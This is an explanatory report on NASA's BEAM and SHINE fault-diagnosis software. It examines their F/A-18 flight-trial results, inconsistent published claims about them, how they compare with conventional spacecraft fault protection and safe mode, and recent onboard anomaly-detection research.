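On 10 August, IMS flagged about five seconds of low oil pressure in the right engine. The aircraft had dived from about 49,000 feet to 3,200, then looped and rolled, and was upside down at the time. Ground staff supplied charts showing that oil pressure may fall below its usual minimum in such manoeuvres. IMS had correctly detected an anomaly, something absent from its training data, but there was no fault for a pilot to fix.

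### The engine shutdowns

On the second flight, the pilot deliberately shut down each engine in turn, the closest the trial came to a planned fault. BEAM did not score either shutdown as an anomaly. Apart from the rotor-speed effect, every channel distance stayed below 0.2, under the 0.3 that Mackey and Iverson considered significant.

This happened because the training data, recorded on the first flight, included a period on the ground with only the right engine running. The crew had started the right engine, switched on the computer and waited two minutes before starting the left. When the pilot shut down the left engine in the air, SHINE's rules identified the same combination of modes. BEAM compared the readings with those from the ground and found them consistent.

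The recording contained no period with only the left engine running, so when the pilot shut down the right engine, BEAM had no stored pattern to use. It marked the period as new and reported zeros instead of calculating channel distances.

IMS flagged both shutdowns. Its data included altitude and air pressure, which BEAM did not receive, so IMS could distinguish an engine that was off on the ground from one that was off in flight.

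Mackey and Iverson argued that BEAM's result was "actually correct", because neither engine was malfunctioning and a shutdown was expected under BEAM's rules. That is a fair defence of the detector, which worked within its rules and training. It is less reassuring about the whole system, because an unintended engine shutdown at altitude is serious, and BEAM might also classify one as normal if it received the same inputs.

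### Conflicting accounts of the F/A-18 results

In September 2006, nine months after Mackey and Iverson's report, NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Tested Prototype of BEAM Software* (2006) stated that BEAM "successfully identified planned anomalies", meaning the shutdowns, with "no false alarms or suspected false-negative results". A false negative is an anomaly the detector misses.

The detailed results contradict the claim about false alarms. BEAM raised persistent false alarms on the first flight, which is one of the 25 the article counts. Mackey and Iverson also blamed incomplete training data and poorly defined modes for most of the unusual behaviour that BEAM and IMS reported on the fifteen flights in August and September. The article's claim might be true of the final version of BEAM, but the article does not limit it to that version.

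The claim about shutdowns has a different problem. If the left engine's shutdown was an anomaly, BEAM produced a false negative by missing it. If it was not an anomaly because the pilot intended it, it can't be counted as an anomaly that BEAM identified. At most, BEAM marked the right engine's shutdown as unfamiliar.

The error may have started in the 2005 report. Its closing summary says both programs can detect "overt anomalies such as engine shut down", but its results section explains why BEAM did not detect them. The results section deserves more weight because it includes the plots and the full reasoning.

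Mackey and Iverson planned to run the shutdown data again with a false mode signal, so that BEAM would not expect an engine to stop. They predicted that BEAM would then detect a mismatch. NASA Tech Briefs does not mention the rerun, so it is unclear whether the magazine based its claim on that test. A successful rerun would show only that BEAM could detect a shutdown when given a false mode signal, not that it had detected one in flight.

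The article also credits BEAM with detecting brief drops in oil and fuel pressure, but Mackey and Iverson attribute the oil-pressure finding to IMS. BEAM did not monitor fuel pressure, and the fuel anomaly it detected was in the flow rate.

### Other missions

In 2008, NASA Spinoff credited SHINE with improving cost, reliability and safety in eight "deep space missions". It named only four of them, and one was the Extreme Ultraviolet Explorer (EUVE), an astronomy satellite that orbited Earth. These are its main claims beyond Voyager and the F/A-18:

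| Mission or project | Claimed use of SHINE | Type of use |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo, a Jupiter probe | Diagnosing problems in the electrical power and explosive-device systems | Probably ground |
| Magellan, a Venus probe | Diagnosing several radio anomalies | Probably ground |
| EUVE | Reducing staffing from three shifts to one | Ground |
| Deep Space Network, NASA's antennas for distant spacecraft | Diagnosing anomalies and recommending how to control radio systems | Ground |
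| X-33 | Managing vehicle health in a JPL avionics experiment | Test; the vehicle never flew |
| Mars Exploration Rovers | No task given | Not stated |
| Joint Strike Fighter, a military jet | Diagnosing faults together with BEAM | Proprietary project; type not stated |

NASA Spinoff does not cite an engineering report for any of these uses. The SHARP papers partly support three of them, but only as plans. Atkinson, Doyle and colleagues expected Magellan's radio team to start using SHARP in August 1990, alongside its existing tools. Magellan reached Venus that same month, which fits poorly with NASA Spinoff's statement that SHINE helped it on the way there. The plan for Galileo also involved its radio link, not the power and explosive-device systems in the later claim. For the Deep Space Network, JPL planned a working system in 1991.

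The X-33 claim cannot refer to a flight, because NASA cancelled the vehicle in 2001 before it was finished. One of BEAM's links to the project was Yang's benchmark, which used recordings from a ground engine test.

None of these accounts clearly shows BEAM or SHINE running aboard a spacecraft in flight. NASA Spinoff mentions work at Ames on "onboard monitoring", but describes it as part of a technology development programme and names no vehicle. The Mars rovers are the most important open case, because the article lists them as current users without specifying whether SHINE ran on the rovers or on computers at JPL. Onboard use seems unlikely, because the rovers had been on Mars for almost two years when Mackey and Iverson, whose team included SHINE's creator, wrote that health-monitoring software still lacked flight experience.

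## How do they relate to the fault protection that spacecraft trust?

Spacecraft already carry fault protection, onboard software that detects dangerous conditions and responds without waiting for commands from the ground. It is much simpler than BEAM or SHINE. It can switch off equipment, change to spare units and turn the spacecraft. Neither BEAM nor SHINE had the authority to take such actions in the trials that engineers documented in detail.

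### Monitors, responses and safe mode

Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes a design that most of the laboratory's missions share. It works in four steps:

1. A monitor compares a measurement with a preset threshold. Some monitors also ignore readings from failed sensors.
2. If the reading is bad, a persistence filter counts how many times in a row this happens, so that a brief glitch does not trigger a response. The delay can also give another monitor time to act first.
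3. If the condition lasts too long, the monitor requests a response, which is a fixed list of commands that engineers wrote in advance. Some responses solve the problem and let the mission carry on.
4. If the fault is more serious, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a minimal, stable state. It turns off nonessential equipment, points in a direction that keeps its temperature safe, switches to an antenna that needs less precise aim, and stops its current command sequence. Then it waits for instructions.

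Engineers put a fault response on board only when people on the ground could not act in time. Even then, people on the ground remain responsible for the diagnosis.

Cassini drew its electricity from three generators and had a response for a sudden loss of power. Morgan's example is a short circuit in one of the generators. The power subsystem has to act first because the main computer may have lost power too. When power has stayed below the threshold for the set time, the subsystem isolates all three generators, turns off nonessential equipment, restores the voltage and switches the essential units back on. Once the main computer is running, the computer reconnects the healthy generators and puts the spacecraft in safe mode.

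Another response handled a loss of commands from Earth. A timer counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the routine treated Cassini as unable to receive commands, put it in safe mode and waited 15 hours for contact. It then tried the spare radio units one after another, with pauses of five to seven hours. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) reports that after almost six days the routine switched to the backup computer and began again. It did not have to identify the fault, because it could keep changing the configuration until a command got through.

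### Why engineers trust it

The responses are few and predictable. Stardust, a comet probe, had one safe-mode response, one for low voltage and one for lost commands, plus some protection for its memory, computers and temperature. Morgan explains that designers keep the behaviour simple by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time and treating any further alarms during a response as symptoms of that fault. Most responses also disable themselves after their final step, so a false alarm cannot make them repeat forever.

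Engineers can prepare for specific failures because they list them beforehand. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a spacecraft whose designers worked out the effects of each potential failure and ranked the failures by severity. Engineers can then test the responses one by one. The tests McDonald describes in *Fault Management In Small Satellites* covered both individual responses and persistence on the flight unit.

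Fault management also has a modest goal. According to a presentation by Muirhead, it has to contain a failure and keep critical functions working until operators can respond. Safe mode can do this even when the software hasn't identified the fault.

But safe mode interrupts the mission. Cassini entered it six times between 1998 and 2010, and its operators originally allowed two weeks for each recovery. At Saturn, Cassini needed three course corrections on every orbit, so a long recovery could have taken it off course. The team therefore added a response that switched to the main antenna after an hour in safe mode. This raised Cassini's transmission rate from 5 to 1,896 bits a second.

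Engineers can improve conventional fault protection during a mission, but it doesn't learn on its own. When cosmic rays kept tripping Cassini's 192 power switches, engineers identified the cause and wrote a new monitor. It checked one switch a second and, after three consecutive detections, carried out a preset action for that switch.

### How much authority BEAM and SHINE had

SHARP only advised Voyager's operators, who made the final decision when its explanations conflicted. The F/A-18 engineers went further and isolated their software from the aircraft's controls. According to Mackey and Iverson, the computer that ran BEAM, SHINE and IMS could read messages on the aircraft's data bus, the shared line between its systems, but never sent any. It connected through a transformer, so a short circuit in the new equipment would not disturb the bus. It ran on a non-essential power supply, and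 the pilot could cut its power with a cockpit switch. The developers changed the software almost every week, and each version needed a simulator test and approval from a NASA Dryden board.

Heavy writing to the computer's storage drive could freeze the software that read the data bus. The team added a watchdog program to restart the software, but it failed to detect the problem on two flights. Because the computer was isolated and controlled nothing on the aircraft, only data was lost.

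BEAM's designers had larger ambitions. In 2002, NASA Tech Briefs presented it as suitable for complete operator control, total autonomy and every level in between. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, propose a scale that makes these levels easier to compare:

| Level | What the onboard software may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Enter safe mode automatically, while people do all the analysis |
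| 1 | Report its own assessment of the spacecraft's condition |
| 2 | Identify faults, forecast risks and propose remedies, but leave people to start any action |
| 3 | Carry out its remedies without approval |
| 4 | Plan and carry out mission activities, with regular human monitoring |
| 5 | Set its own mission plans, with occasional human oversight |

Conventional fault protection is close to level 0, although some of its responses do more than enter safe mode. SHARP did level 2 work, but from the ground. On the F/A-18, BEAM did not reach level 1, because it only saved its findings for engineers to read after landing. The scale separates identifying a fault from acting on it, so a level 2 system may diagnose a fault far better than a safe-mode monitor does but have no authority to fix it. Baker and Phillips admit that some of their terms are open to interpretation and that the scale gives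 designers little practical help.

### The case for more authority

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) write in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* that fixed limits work for known failures but cannot anticipate slow degradation or unknown faults. In *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues write that rule-based systems also struggle with new faults, and with failures that interact. Both criticisms support BEAM's approach, but the criticism of rules also applies to SHINE.

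Gomez and colleagues give the example of Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The force of its legs unfolding probably produced a false touchdown signal, which the software stored. When the lander began checking for touchdown 40 metres above the surface, it read the stored signal and cut its engines. Software that also checked the altimeter could have detected the contradiction. BEAM looks for disagreements between channels, but nobody has shown that it would have detected this one in time. The accident is also a warning about letting software act on a false signal.

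Long signal delays mean that a spacecraft must be able to act on some faults without waiting for Earth. If a valve stuck open while Cassini was pressurising its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level during the hour or more that the first bad reading took to reach Earth. But Cassini already had fault protection for tank pressure. BEAM or SHINE would help most with faults that need a quick response but for which engineers have not prepared one.

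A tool that judges a spacecraft's condition could also reduce the amount of telemetry the spacecraft sends. Demand for NASA's Deep Space Network sometimes exceeds capacity by more than 40%, according to *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Yermakov, Yun and colleagues, 2025). To send a short summary instead of the raw data, BEAM would need authority over what the spacecraft reports, but not over its equipment. Even this limited authority is risky, because if BEAM missed a fault, engineers on the ground might not have the data to find it.

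### Objections and the developers' answers

BEAM depends on its training data, but its designers said it could learn from unfamiliar data after people had reviewed it. NASA Tech Briefs also claimed in 2002 that BEAM could correctly isolate anomalies well outside its training, and that people only had to supply examples of normal behaviour. The F/A-18 trial supports what the designers said more than it supports the two claims in NASA Tech Briefs. Retraining helped, but BEAM could not score the right engine's shutdown, and engineers had to redesign its operating modes. Learning from reviewed data also helps little with an event that happens only once, such as entering orbit around a planet.

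Mackey and Iverson called the rules that define the operating modes "somewhat ad hoc" and said that the boundaries were open to interpretation. Nearly automatic retraining made the boundaries easier to redraw, but engineers still have to judge whether they are in the right places. For example, BEAM missed the left engine's shutdown because its modes did not distinguish between being in flight and being on the ground.

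False alarms matter more when software can act on them. SHARP once wrongly diagnosed a fault in Voyager's antenna pointing during a manoeuvre its rules did not cover. An operator could ignore the warning, but an automatic correction might have turned a healthy spacecraft the wrong way. BEAM's sensitivity can be adjusted to limit false alarms. The developers also proposed a higher-level program to check whether BEAM and IMS agreed, but it had not been built at the time.

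A persistence filter might help too, but it would be hard to tune. BEAM's alarm usually tripped only at the peak of a disturbance, so a filter that required many consecutive alarms could hide real anomalies. Mackey and Iverson acknowledged that they had too little data to ensure reliable detection of the likely range of faults, and suggested simulating many faults to supply more.

Verification is harder for BEAM than for a fixed response because BEAM's decisions depend on learned patterns as well as rules. On the F/A-18, the ten modes of each engine made 100 possible combinations, although many could never occur. The developers said engineers could inspect the stored patterns and trace each conclusion back through steps with a physical meaning. This helps people understand a result and find errors, but it does not prove that the next decision will be safe. JPL has also worked on formal validation,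 which checks a design systematically against its requirements. NASA Tech Briefs' *Formal Validation of Model-Based Fault Management Design Solutions* (2015) describes this work for fault management based on explicit models.

### Changing SHINE's rules in flight

SHINE can translate its rules into C++, a conventional programming language, and compile them. The compiled rules run fast, but engineers have to stop the application and load a new version to change one. On a spacecraft, this may mean replacing a large part of the software at once.

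The SHINE virtual machine, which NASA Tech Briefs described in 2008, instead translates the rules into Tiny C, an interpreted version of C. Another program reads and carries out the Tiny C instructions as the application runs, so engineers can replace some of the rules while the rest of the application keeps working.

The same developers also created an XML format for sending new rules to spacecraft more efficiently. XML labels text so that different programs can read it. According to *XML-Based SHINE Knowledge Base Interchange Language* (James, Mackey and Tikidjian, 2008), the format was designed for both SHINE and Livingstone, a NASA diagnosis engine that reasons from models of a spacecraft's components. The paper mentions spacecraft equipped with SHINE but does not name any.

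NASA Tech Briefs overstates the safety of live updates when it says the virtual machine allows them "without the risk of software validation problems". The method avoids a restart and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, so engineers may have less to retest. But the new rules can still be wrong, and a correct rule can cause trouble if its conclusion triggers an older one. NASA Tech Briefs gives no test results showing that the virtual machine prevents these problems.

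Small mistakes can put a spacecraft into safe mode. According to Morgan, three of Cassini's six entries into safe mode came from mistakes in software settings or command sequences. One attitude-control setting was too sensitive, one sequence lacked a telemetry mode, and another lacked a pointing direction.

Combining SHINE with BEAM adds another problem, because BEAM's stored patterns depend on SHINE's mode rules. Even if a live update installed new rules correctly, BEAM could still compare the machine with the wrong pattern. The new rules and patterns would need testing together, as they did on the F/A-18.

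### Onboard diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Fixed limits are still the normal starting point in recent JPL research. Yermakov and colleagues, from the University of Washington and JPL, report that operations engineers have traditionally monitored spacecraft data by hand, mainly with thresholds on individual channels. Their detector, TranAD+, is a neural network that learns from past data. Like BEAM, it flags unusual moments and estimates how much each channel contributed, but the researchers do not present it as derived from BEAM.

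Yermakov and colleagues tested TranAD+ on six datasets, including one from the Deep Space Network. It had the best F1 score on four of them. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and missed anomalies. TranAD+ did worse than two rival methods on the smallest dataset, from the Curiosity Mars rover, and they observed that it tends to work better with more data. TranAD+ shows engineers on the ground where to look, and they take any action themselves.

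For onboard use, Gomez and colleagues, from MIT and JPL, tested a program called Mini-ME in 2026. They had in mind Endurance, a proposed lunar rover that would have to travel at least 2,500 kilometres. Mini-ME estimates the probability of each possible operating mode, including faulty ones. Engineers work out the possible modes and the transitions between them beforehand, which leaves the rover with a fairly simple calculation:

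new probability of mode S′ ∝ P(o | S′) × Σ P(S′ | S, u) × B(S)

Here B(S) is the previous probability of mode S, u is the latest command and o is the latest observation. The sum over all previous modes predicts the next one. The first term adjusts this prediction by how well each mode explains the observation.

In an invented example, the predicted chance of an electrical overload is 5%, and a high current reading is nine times as likely with an overload as without one. One high reading raises the probability of an overload to about 32%. If the mode is unlikely to change between readings, a second raises it to about 81%. Mini-ME can therefore treat repeated readings as stronger evidence of a fault, a little like a persistence filter, but it also takes account of the rover's commands.

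In one simulation, Gomez and colleagues added an unexpected electrical load while the rover was driving. Mini-ME quickly identified a higher load than expected, then returned to its normal estimate when the fault ended. Random noise in the current readings did not change its diagnosis. But the test used a simplified battery model and no rover hardware, and engineers had set the thresholds and probabilities by hand. Gomez and colleagues trace their approach to earlier work at MIT and NASA Ames, including Livingstone, rather than to BEAM or SHINE. Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1 as part of a system that had the authority to diagnose faults and take corrective action, though it required a lot of computing.

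Learned detectors must meet further requirements before they can act on their own. Capelli and colleagues, from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and the European Space Agency, argue that operators must be able to trace how a detector reached its result. They say each alert should include a confidence level and evidence tied to physical quantities, and the software must fit on a spacecraft's limited computer.

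Researchers tested a neural network on real telemetry from four reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing speed. A second program examined the network's internal activity to help identify the type of anomaly and the wheel involved. The network separated normal data from anomalies almost perfectly, but the researchers had made the anomalies by adding artificial disturbances to healthy recordings.

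Capelli and colleagues set the alarm threshold to keep false alarms below one in 1,000 normal samples. At that limit, a detector that checked one sample a second could raise up to 86 false alarms a day. Engineers might accept this rate for alerts that a person or another program checks first, but it would be far too high if each alarm put the spacecraft in safe mode.
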